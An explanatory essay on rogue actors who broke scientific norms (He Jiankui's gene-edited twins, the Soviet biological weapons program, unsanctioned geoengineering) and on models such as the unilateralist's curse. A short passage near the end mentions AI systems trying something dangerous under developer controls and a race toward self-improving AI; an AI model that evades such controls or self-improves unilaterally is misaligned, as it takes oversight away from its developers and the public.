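# Rogue actors who defied scientific safety norms, and what failed to stop them

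## What scientists and states had agreed before the rules were broken

Scientists sometimes agree not to do something they know how to do. Most keep to such agreements, but a few do not. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The Soviet Union enlarged a secret biological weapons program just as it signed a treaty banning such weapons. A handful of companies and individuals have put sulphur into the sky or iron into the sea to change the climate, although international bodies had called for restraint. In each case the agreement was already in place, and the people who bore the risk had no say in the decision to break it.

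A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a field may do, whether or not a law backs it. A rogue actor is a person, company or state that knowingly does what its field or treaty partners have agreed not to do. Some people called rogue actors dispute the label, and their case is stronger in some fields than in others because the agreements differed considerably in how much they covered and whom they bound.

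### Norms, guidelines, regulations and treaties

A norm can exist without being written down. A professional guideline is a norm that scientists have written down in a statement by an academy, a learned society or a conference committee. Journals, funders and colleagues may shun someone who ignores it, but no court will enforce it. Self-regulation is the control of research through such statements, committees and peer pressure, without state enforcement.

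A regulation comes from a government body with authority over the people it addresses, and it can carry a penalty such as a fine or the loss of a licence. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and it normally affects scientists and companies only through the national laws those states pass to carry it out. Treaty members also adopt decisions and resolutions at their meetings, which record a common position but often create no new legal duty. People tend to call these decisions and resolutions bans or moratoria, which can suggest that governments agreed to more than they did.

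### Germline editing before 2018

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR, a tool researchers adapted for this purpose in 2012, made it cheap and fairly accurate. Most medical uses alter somatic cells, such as blood cells, and the change ends with the patient. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. Scientists worried in particular that the tool sometimes cuts at the wrong place (an off-target mutation) and sometimes edits only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism). Neither a future child nor that child's descendants can agree to these risks, as an adult can for the sake of a treatment.

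By 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University had edited human embryos in the laboratory, using embryos that could never have developed into a child. The experiment divided the field. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes mostly hostile reactions from Western scientists, while the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended the experiment as basic research. Qiu and the critics disagreed about laboratory research, but both held that nobody should use an edited embryo to make a baby.

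The organising committee of an international summit in Washington put that shared position in writing in December 2015. The American, British and Chinese academies hosted the summit, and two of the committee's twelve members came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee's statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), accepted laboratory research on embryos but said that researchers should not use edited embryos to establish a pregnancy. It called any clinical use "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Even then, clinical use should proceed only under regulatory oversight.

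This was only a guideline. The committee spoke only for itself and acknowledged that each nation has the authority to regulate within its own borders. It did not name anyone to decide when the two conditions had been met, but it asked the academies to set up a standing forum.

Fourteen months later, a committee of the two US academies relaxed this position slightly. The National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017) concluded that trials of germline editing "could be permitted" in the future for serious conditions. The committee set seven criteria, including the absence of reasonable alternatives, a gene with a convincingly demonstrated link to a serious disease, credible data on risks and benefits, and plans to follow the health of several generations. Broad societal consensus was not among them. The committee instead asked for continued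 reassessment with ongoing public input, which is a lower bar. It also said that the technique was not ready for human trials, but that caution does not mean prohibition.

A scientist could read this as either "not yet" or a checklist. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, a critique from an advocacy group, called the conclusion a striking departure from legal prohibitions in dozens of countries and from the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that forbids germline modification. China has never joined that treaty. In the United States, Congress had used a budget clause to bar the Food and Drug Administration from spending federal money on reviewing such trials, so nobody could get one approved. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that 70 had policies against heritable editing and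 none allowed it. Research policy rarely comes closer to unanimity, but the agreement was only that nobody should do this now, and whether anybody ever should remained open.

China's rules against implanting genetically modified embryos were clear, but their legal form was weak. In *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) found that before the affair no Chinese law directly addressed germline editing, and that the relevant provisions were scattered across several ministries' rules and documents. The most important provisions dated from 2003. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, which tracks gene-editing rules by country, two Ministry of Health documents prohibited manipulating human embryos for reproduction. A third, issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, required researchers to destroy genetically modified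 embryos after 14 days and never to implant them in a human or an animal.

All of these ranked as ministerial guidelines. Chinese instruments range from national laws to administrative regulations, departmental rules and, at the bottom, normative documents, which *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, a review of the country's embryo legislation, classes as having no legal effect. According to *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule*, the ministries wrote the 2003 stem cell guidelines largely to answer foreign concerns, since embryo research had caused little controversy in China. A fertility clinic that broke the rules could lose its licence, but this was a much smaller threat to a scientist who did not run a clinic. Investigators later described He's work as banned in China, but the court convicted him of illegal medical practice, as *Making sense of it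 all* recounts. Prosecutors had no criminal provision aimed at germline editing.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The norm against biological weapons had by far the strongest legal footing. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and has been in force since 26 March 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. They must also destroy any they hold, not help others acquire them, and pass whatever national measures the ban requires.

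The convention forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same material can be lawful in one facility and unlawful in another. Much of the equipment and knowledge in biology is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant, for example, need many of the same things. To identify a violation, an outsider would have to establish what a facility is for, which is hard from a distance.

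The natural remedy would be verification, meaning inspections and other checks that parties to an agreement are complying, but the BWC has no formal system for it. Members may consult one another, and a member that suspects a breach may ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union held a veto there, as Russia does now. In practice each government vouched for itself. In January 1976 the heads of US federal departments certified to the president that their departments were in full compliance. Moscow's commitment was much less reliable. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, dates a massive expansion of the Soviet program to the time of the signing.

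Governments have tried to close this gap for three decades. Talks on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. The members created a new working group in 2022, and its final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for years, reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. They were still arguing over whether any verification arrangement could be legally binding. The draft provides for another working group to discuss the subject, so inspections would not start soon even if the December session succeeded.

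Guthrie also defends the BWC as it stands. Many commentators expected biological weapons to spread widely over the past half-century, but they did not, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. He may well be right, but without inspections nobody can say with confidence how many secret programs there have been.

### Geoengineering, in the air and at sea

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, and the unsanctioned releases have involved two forms of it. One, stratospheric aerosol injection, places reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Volcanoes show that this works. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, which cooled the planet by roughly 0.3°C for a couple of years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions* page. The particles fall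 out within a few years, so lasting cooling would require replacing them continually, and stopping suddenly could make temperatures rise quickly.

Ocean iron fertilisation means adding iron to seawater to grow plankton that take up carbon dioxide. Its supporters hope some of the carbon then sinks and stays in the deep ocean for centuries, but nobody has yet shown that this happens. Possible side effects include harmful algal blooms and loss of oxygen in the water.

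The text usually cited on geoengineering in general is an October 2010 decision by the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the wording, which "invites" governments to "consider the guidance" that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered. This is milder than a moratorium, although many, including the EPA, call it one. The decision exempts small-scale research in a controlled setting if it meets certain conditions, and a footnote describes geoengineering as large-scale. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), concludes that the very smallest experiments generally fall outside the decision. A company that releases a few balloons can therefore argue that it has not violated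 the decision.

Governments have reaffirmed the paragraph several times without making it binding. In 2012 they acknowledged that no effective global control mechanism existed and that they had no common view of where to put one. In 2016, in the decision printed in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, they recalled their earlier finding that existing international law formed "an incomplete basis for global regulation". The 2024 version, as the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024) quotes it, "urges" members to ensure implementation, a stronger verb than the original. When the secretariat asked in 2013 and again in 2015 what measures governments had taken, five countries out of more than 190 replied. The United States, where the best-known balloon company operates, has never ratified the convention.

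The sea has firmer rules, because the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996 are binding treaties against dumping waste there. In 2007 a US company, Planktos, proposed to fertilise the ocean and sell carbon credits for it, and the treaties' members had to decide whether that was dumping. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) sets out their 2008 resolution, which held that the treaties cover ocean fertilisation, that research may go ahead under certain conditions, and that anything else "should not be allowed". The members added an assessment framework for research projects in 2010, and they have tried to prevent profit-seeking by requiring that legitimate research bring no one financial gain.

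A resolution of this kind is not binding, but it carries more weight than the biodiversity decision because it guides how members read a treaty that does bind them. In 2013 the members tried to make the rule binding with an amendment that changed "should not" to "shall not". The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the protocol's 55 parties, or 37, have ratified it. Nine had accepted it by 2025, according to the International Maritime Organization's *Marine geoengineering*, so the one rule written to bind states specifically on ocean fertilisation was still not in force. Governments had made even less progress on the stratosphere. As of July 2025, the EPA knew of no international framework for governing solar geoengineering research or deployment.

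### Where others might stop a defiant actor

Written rules alone stop only people who want to follow them. Stopping anyone else requires further action, which is possible at six points.

- Review. A committee examines a proposal before the work starts and can refuse it. In China a national expert committee set ethics policy, but committees inside hospitals and other institutions did the actual reviewing. A committee can only judge what someone submits to it, and it depends on the papers being honest.
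- Colleagues. Students, collaborators, advisers and technicians often see the work long before anyone else does. To be of use they have to understand what they are seeing, think it wrong, and know whom to tell. Secret programs attack the understanding through compartmentation, which means dividing the work so that each participant knows only a small part of it.
- Outside detection. Inspectors, journalists, foreign intelligence services or scientists elsewhere notice that something is going on. The useful measure is the detection lag, the time between the start of a forbidden activity and its becoming known to outsiders. If the lag is longer than the project, detection comes too late to prevent anything.
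- Proof. Suspicion has to become evidence that will persuade a court, or governments that would rather not be persuaded. Dual use helps the accused here, because there is nearly always an innocent explanation to offer.
- Cost. Money, equipment and skill keep most people from even trying. This barrier needs nobody's vigilance, but it tends to fall as a technology matures, as it did with CRISPR.
- Punishment. Prison, sanctions or a ruined career come after the act, so their preventive value lies in what the next person expects. They also need a law that fits the offence and a authority able to reach the offender.

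Review, colleagues and cost are separate obstacles, and any one of them can be enough to prevent the act. Detection, proof and punishment depend on one another. A government must notice the act before it will try to prove it, and must prove it before it can punish it, so an actor who defeats one step also escapes the later ones.

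## Why one careless actor can outweigh many careful ones

A barrier against breaking a norm has to stop everyone in the field who might try. Economists and philosophers have built several models of why this is hard. The models differ mainly in what they assume about the person who breaks the norm, who may be lazy, mistaken, or pursuing something the others do not want.

### The lowest dyke

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists used to assume that contributions to it add up, so that if one person neglects their part, the group loses only that person's share. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds the stretch of dyke along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others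 are. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the 1983 paper, gives this weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the protection everyone gets. A best-shot good follows the opposite rule, X = max xᵢ. If ten laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the public needs only one of them to succeed.

When a scientific field agrees not to do something, it faces a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. For those who want the forbidden thing done, the same situation is a best-shot problem, because one success is enough. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analysed contests with this asymmetry and found equilibria in which a single attacker makes all of its side's effort.

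Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, reproduces a two-person example from a later textbook. Contributing costs each person 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute. Neither can free ride on the other, because anyone who doesn't contribute loses the benefit too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments in which people behaved much as this reasoning predicts, with the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot ones.

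But the hope depends on the weakest member living on the island. An islander who owns a boat and plans to leave has little reason to build anything. A scientist is in much the same position if he stands to win fame from a forbidden experiment while someone else's child bears the risk.

Brooks objects that a nervous islander in the story could protect himself from flooding through his neighbour's neglect by building a dyke around his whole property, at 50% more cost. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of harm. Vaccines and border controls give a country some separate protection against a disease, but no country can separately protect its share of the stratosphere.

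### The arithmetic of many actors

Few actors are perfectly careful or certain to offend. Suppose that each of n actors has some chance of going ahead, and call it pᵢ for actor i. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is the product of their separate chances of holding back. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose twenty laboratories could each carry out a forbidden experiment. Nineteen have a 1% chance of doing so and the last has a 50% chance. The chance that all nineteen hold back is 0.99^19, or about 83%. Multiplying by the last laboratory's 50% chance of holding back gives a 41% chance that nobody goes ahead, so the chance that at least one does is about 59%.

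A training programme that halved the risk at all nineteen careful laboratories would lower the overall risk only to about 55%, while halving the risk at the worst laboratory would lower it to about 38%. Making the nineteen perfectly safe would still leave a 50% risk, whereas stopping the worst laboratory altogether would leave 17%.

Most of the difference arises because the worst laboratory has more risk to remove. Each percentage point removed there also counts for about twice as much as one removed at a careful laboratory, because half the time the worst laboratory goes ahead anyway and the careful one's restraint makes no difference.

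This argument assumes that one actor is much more likely than the others to go ahead. If a hundred laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and only a measure that reaches all of them will help much. A regulator would need to know how the risk is spread before choosing whether to target one actor or all of them. Often it will not know, because the worst actor has good reason to look like the rest.

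### When everyone means well

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that the danger can be large even if every actor wants only what is best for everyone. They imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet with reflective particles. Nineteen conclude that the harm would exceed the benefit, but one concludes the opposite and goes ahead. The nation with the most optimistic estimate has then decided for the whole world.

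The more actors who can each take a harmful step on their own judgment, the more likely it is that one of them will. This is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

In their model, the act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then wrongly proceeds only when the error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. With ten such actors, at least one wrongly proceeds 82% of the time, and with four, the chance is about half. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

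The curse weakens quickly as the harm grows relative to the errors in actors' estimates. If V is −2 with the same errors, the chance that at least one of ten actors proceeds falls to 21%, and at −3 it is about 1%. Estimates of what a new technology will do tend to vary widely, so even a very harmful act can fall within the range where the curse is strong.

Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but in 1859 Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

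### When one actor wants something different

An actor can also impose a bad outcome on everyone else without making any mistake. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2015) modeled this for geoengineering in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. His "free driver" supplies too much of something cheap, whereas a free rider leaves others to pay for something expensive, such as cutting emissions. He assumed that cooling the planet costs so little that a country can treat it as free, and that other countries cannot easily reverse it. Countries suffer from heat to different degrees, so they want different amounts of cooling, and the one that wants the most sets the amount for all of them.

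Suppose five countries with equal populations want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of cooling. Without any rule, the world gets 10. Weitzman proposed a vote in which raising the level takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes a quarter. In this example the level would settle at 2, because only three of the five countries would vote for more and only one for less. He proved that this rule minimizes total loss if people mind each unit of excess three times as much as each unit of shortfall. With that weighting, the free driver's 10 units cause more than six times the loss of the voted level, and over four times the loss of no cooling at all.

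Weitzman chose the three-to-one ratio somewhat arbitrarily and called the whole proposal naive. It would work only if the country that wants 10 units accepted the vote or feared the penalties for ignoring it, and he conceded that binding international votes have very few precedents.

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the free-driver idea in an experiment with real money and no mention of the climate. In each group, six two-person teams chose how much to add to a common total. Two teams earned the most at a total of 2, two at 6 and two at 10, while the group as a whole earned the most at 6. The average total was 9.8, and the groups earned 82% of the maximum possible.

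In a second version, the teams could also cancel one another's contributions. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but earnings fell to 34% of the maximum. The teams kept overshooting and undershooting, and they hit 6 in only 4.4% of cases. Only six groups played each version, and the game left out uncertainty about side effects. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that countries can keep a free driver in check by retaliating.

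### Misjudgment, indifference and deliberate violation

An actor who is honestly mistaken may stop when given new information, such as better data or the news that nineteen competent peers turned down the same proposal.

It has much less effect on an actor who understands the harm but does not mind it because other people will bear it. That actor needs a reason to care, such as liability, compulsory insurance or a fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem among AI companies, which have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Those features also make liability hard to enforce, because a court has to trace the harm to its source.

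Someone who knowingly breaks the agreement usually hides it. Stopping them takes verification, control over money and materials, and a credible threat of punishment. Open consultation may even help them learn what others can detect.

In practice these failings overlap. A scientist who knowingly breaks a norm is a rogue actor, even if they sincerely believe that the norm is wrong and that patients will benefit. Colleagues might be able to dissuade such a person, but only if they hear of the plan in time. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone is sincere or indifferent, and anyone caught has good reason to claim an honest mistake. A field would therefore be unwise to rely on remedies that work only on people who mean well.

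### Pooling judgments, deferring and vetoing

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for those people. Anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to do this, and the table applies some of them to five actors with the same errors as before, first for a harmful act (V = −1) and then for an equally beneficial one (V = +1).

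| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Members pool their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 99% |
| Any member may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Having everyone share what they know works best, but sometimes the information itself is dangerous. Choosing one member to decide for the group also helps, even if the choice is arbitrary. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of the tallest member, whose judgment is no better than anyone else's. The arrangement still reduces the risk because only that person's mistake, rather than any member's, can lead the group to act wrongly.

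A veto almost eliminates the harmful act, but it also blocks the beneficial one more often than not. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a unanimity rule as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto resolutions in this way. A veto makes most sense when mistakes are irreversible and waiting does little harm.

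Actors who cannot talk to one another can still each require a higher estimate of an act's value before proceeding. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case in which the true values of possible acts vary about as much as the actors' errors in estimating them. Two actors should each proceed only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. Four actors who follow that rule will carry out an act worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with half the time if each acts on any positive estimate. Armstrong proved that when actors share the same goals and the same kind of evidence, none can improve the expected result by departing alone from the best common rule, so well-meaning people who understand the problem would not need anyone to enforce it.

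Deferring to existing institutions is simpler, and it has sometimes worked. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. But deferring to national law only moves the curse from individuals to countries, because the country that views the act most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

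Bostrom and colleagues also consider a nation that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead regardless of the result. They suggest that the other nations might exclude it from the vote, partly out of fairness and partly to encourage compliance, but excluding it would not stop the project.

### Where the models mislead

The arithmetic of many actors and the curse both assume that actors decide independently, which is rarely true. Scientists read the same journals and tend to make the same mistakes. If ten actors share the same error, they amount to one actor, and the chance of a wrongful act in the earlier example drops from 82% to 16%. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all ten, the chance is about 54%. Shared errors also weaken the remedies, because pooling estimates cannot cancel a mistake that everyone makes. If errors are independent, the average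 of ten estimates would almost never make the harmful act look worthwhile, but if half the variance is shared, it would do so about 9% of the time.

Actors also respond to one another. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an actor's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and that their restraint is evidence against acting. The essay considers fifteen researchers deciding whether to publish a paper, each of whom judges its merits correctly 75% of the time. If they all simply follow their own judgment, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. If they reason strategically, each researcher who judges the paper favourably publishes only about 15% of the time, and a harmful paper gets published about 43% of the time. Pooling their judgments in a majority vote would help much more, cutting that figure to about 2%.

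People can also learn from a failed attempt. *Safety Cases* (2024), a work on advanced AI, calls the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ naive because developers who see one system try something dangerous and fail will tighten their controls before the next one tries. This only works if the first attempt fails and the developers notice it.

A careless actor can also give careful ones a reason to follow. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines the argument that a developer might as well start AI systems improving themselves because somebody else will. Suppose that acting brings the actor a benefit of 1 and does 1.5 of harm to everyone, including the actor, and that the harm is the same however many act. Nobody wants to go first, since the first to act loses 0.5. Once somebody has acted, everyone else is already losing 1.5, and joining in reduces that loss to 0.5. A false rumour that somebody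 has acted can have the same effect.

The objection to deference is that it blocks good acts as well as bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues admit that defiance has sometimes proved justified and that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past scholars may have deferred far too much for other reasons, so that a bias towards acting alone happened to offset the excess. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that conformity can strengthen groups that deserve no help, such as a criminal cartel, which lasts longer if none of its members defects.

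The value of deferring to the group therefore depends heavily on who belongs to it. A vote limited to those able to carry out the act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought it wrong, and everyone who would suffer the consequences. This seems a better reason to widen the vote than to let each actor decide alone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that societies already manage most of the problem. For example, a chemist can advance a doubtful drug candidate because many later stages of testing exist to catch its side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such safeguards are missing or untested. Transferring an edited embryo has no comparable later stage, because the result cannot be withdrawn once a child is born.

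## How He Jiankui's embryo trial got past reviewers and colleagues

He Jiankui's trial ran for well over a year, and neither his university nor the dozens of scientists around him stopped it, though several of the scientists told him it was wrong. The public learned of it in November 2018, a month after the twins' birth.

He Jiankui had trained as a physicist and had never run a clinical trial. He earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas under the bioengineer Michael Deem, then worked at Stanford under Stephen Quake, an inventor of DNA-sequencing technology. In 2012 he moved to the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech), a new and well-funded university in Shenzhen. He founded a company there, Direct Genomics, that built sequencing machines using a method Quake had invented. The science journalist Cohen found in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* that He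 Jiankui later shared his plans with many scientists he had met through this company.

### From the ethics application to the announcement

Investigators in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, later concluded that He began secretly assembling a team in June 2016. In January 2017 he attended a small meeting on gene editing in Berkeley, California, organised by Jennifer Doudna, who helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, and the Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut. He described editing mouse and monkey embryos, as well as human embryos that could not develop into children. He also told the audience that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Doudna was unimpressed by the talk because other Chinese groups had already published similar laboratory work.

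Five weeks later, on 7 March 2017, he applied for ethical approval at the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. In the application, he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and predicted the greatest medical achievement since in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The approval form has seven signatures.

The same month, he began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, through Baihualin, an AIDS support group in Beijing. The physicist Cheng (2019), who attended the same Chinese university as He, cites a magazine report that the advertisement offered free IVF and sperm washing, a procedure that removes the virus before fertilisation. Together these would normally have cost about $36,000. More than 200 couples came forward. Couples learned that the project involved gene editing only after they passed the first selection.

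On 10 June 2017, He Jiankui and a postdoctoral researcher met two couples in a conference room at SUSTech and took them through the consent forms in 50 minutes, while Deem and the Chinese genome scientist Yu Jun watched. Both couples agreed to take part. Six more joined the study, and seven of the eight went through with embryo editing.

In public, He still spoke of edited babies as something for the future. In July 2017, without mentioning that his own trial had begun, he told a CRISPR conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that a single failure might kill the entire field. His last slide was about Jesse Gelsinger, who had died in a gene therapy trial in 1999.

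The first transfer of an edited embryo failed. In April 2018 He Jiankui told Quake and several others connected with Direct Genomics that a woman was pregnant. Marilynn Marchione, chief medical writer of the Associated Press (AP), recalls in the Science History Institute's *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) that a source also tipped her off that month. The tip was too vague to publish, and she had no details until a second source came forward in August. The twins were born in October.

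He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, planned to announce the births a month or two after an international gene-editing summit in Hong Kong in late November, with a journal article and an exclusive AP story appearing together. The plan failed because *Nature*, where He Jiankui hoped to publish, requires authors to register clinical trials. On 8 November he posted a description of the trial in China's public registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found it and published the story on 25 November. *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) recounts these events.

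AP then released its own, longer report, and He posted five videos online announcing the birth of "Lulu and Nana". On 28 November he presented his data in Hong Kong, with more than a million people watching online, and revealed that a second woman was pregnant. The trial took almost 21 months to detect, counting from the ethics application, or about 29 months, counting from when the investigators said it began.

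### What the edit was for, and what it did

The CCR5 gene encodes one of the surface proteins that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A natural variant of the gene, which lacks 32 DNA letters, occurs in about 10% of northern Europeans but is rare in Asia. It blocks entry by some types of HIV, though not all, and it weakens resistance to West Nile virus and influenza.

He Jiankui set out to disable the CCR5 gene in embryos. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* quotes his announcement, in which he said that his team had put the editing tool, CRISPR, into the egg just after the sperm. CRISPR cuts the gene, and errors in the cell's repair of the cut can stop the gene from working.

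The twins did not need the edit to avoid catching HIV from their father, because He Jiankui's team had washed the sperm before fertilisation, which reliably keeps the virus from reaching the child. The edit could only protect the girls against infection later in life, which people have simpler ways to avoid. He Jiankui told the couples he wanted to spare their children the stigma the fathers had endured. When the Harvard chemist David Liu asked him in Hong Kong what unmet medical need these particular patients had, He spoke about the burden of HIV in general.

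By his own account, the experiment had only partly worked. One twin had changes in both copies of CCR5, but the other had a change in only one, so HIV could still infect her cells. Both had new mutations with unknown effects instead of the natural 32-letter deletion. He had not tested whether the first twin's cells resisted HIV. His unpublished manuscript proposed to do so later with blood samples, and to monitor both girls' health for 18 years.

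Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the manuscript for AP before the news broke. Musunuru saw evidence of off-target mutations and mosaicism. If he is right, even the twin with two altered copies may have some cells that HIV can enter.

He Jiankui had sequenced the embryos before transferring them, so he could have seen these problems in time. Musunuru at first thought that He had understood the data and gone ahead anyway for fame. Musunuru began to suspect incompetence after watching He present the same charts in Hong Kong, apparently unaware of how bad they looked to other experts. If He had misunderstood the data, an independent expert who saw it before the transfer might have changed his mind, but the trial's secrecy prevented such a review.

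The genetic findings still rest on He's own data. Musunuru was sure the data were real, partly because he tried to fake similar charts in his laboratory and could not. But Dana Carroll, a gene-editing scientist at the University of Utah, pointed out in 2019 that nobody independent had tested the girls' blood to confirm the edit.

Little is known about the children since then. By August 2019, when Cohen's article appeared, Chinese authorities had released nothing about the twins' health or the outcome of the second pregnancy. In December 2019 the state news agency Xinhua reported He's conviction and said that three gene-edited babies had been born. When people asked on social media what had happened to the twins, censors removed their posts. No independent medical assessment of any of the three children appears to have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the editing has harmed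 them. Some of this secrecy is justified, because naming the children would also expose their fathers' HIV status.

### How the formal checks failed

After the news broke, HarMoniCare said that its ethics committee had never met to discuss the project and that the signatures on the approval were probably forged. *Making sense of it all* quotes the findings of the Guangdong investigators, who also concluded that He had forged the review papers. But the investigators published no documents and included no outsiders, and He had not publicly admitted any wrongdoing by the time Cohen wrote.

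The hospital had reasons to deny involvement. Its parent company had signed a cooperation agreement with Direct Genomics in 2015, and Lin Zhitong, whom the form named as the committee's chair, was a former director of Direct Genomics. If the committee did sign, it approved work that ministry guidelines had forbidden since 2003, and its chair had ties to He. If the signatures were forged, nobody in a position to stop the trial checked the form against the hospital's records. Even if it was forged, the form was useful to He, who told at least one worried colleague that an ethics board had approved his plans. In October 2018, AP reporters noticed that the hospital named on the form was not the one where the editing and transfers took place.

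SUSTech said that it had known nothing and that the work had happened off campus, but the first consent meeting took place on its premises. The university also pointed out that He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, when the trial was already eleven months old. He Jiankui said the terms of his leave allowed him to keep running his laboratory and recruiting students.

None of this proves that administrators knew about the babies, but they had reasons not to look too closely at a successful entrepreneur. The university and the city of Shenzhen together owned more than half of one of his companies, and state television had celebrated his sequencing machine in 2017. He also paid for much of the trial himself, so no outside funder was in a position to ask about the later stages.

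The fertility clinic's blood test should have excluded every couple in the study, because Chinese rules bar people with HIV from assisted reproduction. According to the investigators, He's team sent healthy people to give blood in the couples' place. The test failed because nobody confirmed whose blood it was. The investigators also found that He had directed individual practitioners to edit and transfer the embryos.

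The ban on treating people with HIV also made the couples easier to recruit. They could not lawfully get IVF elsewhere in China, so He was offering them a rare chance to have children. Marchione compared them to a starving prisoner offered food. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the value of the treatment, care and daily allowances at $40,000. As Musunuru read the consent form, couples who withdrew would have to repay the medical costs and might owe a penalty larger than an average Chinese annual income.

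The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. It mentioned that editing might miss its target but did not explain what that could mean for a child. *Making sense of it all* also faults the team for not telling couples that sperm washing could prevent infection by itself. The couples had presumably heard of washing, since the advertisement offered it, but they may not have realised that it made editing unnecessary for preventing infection.

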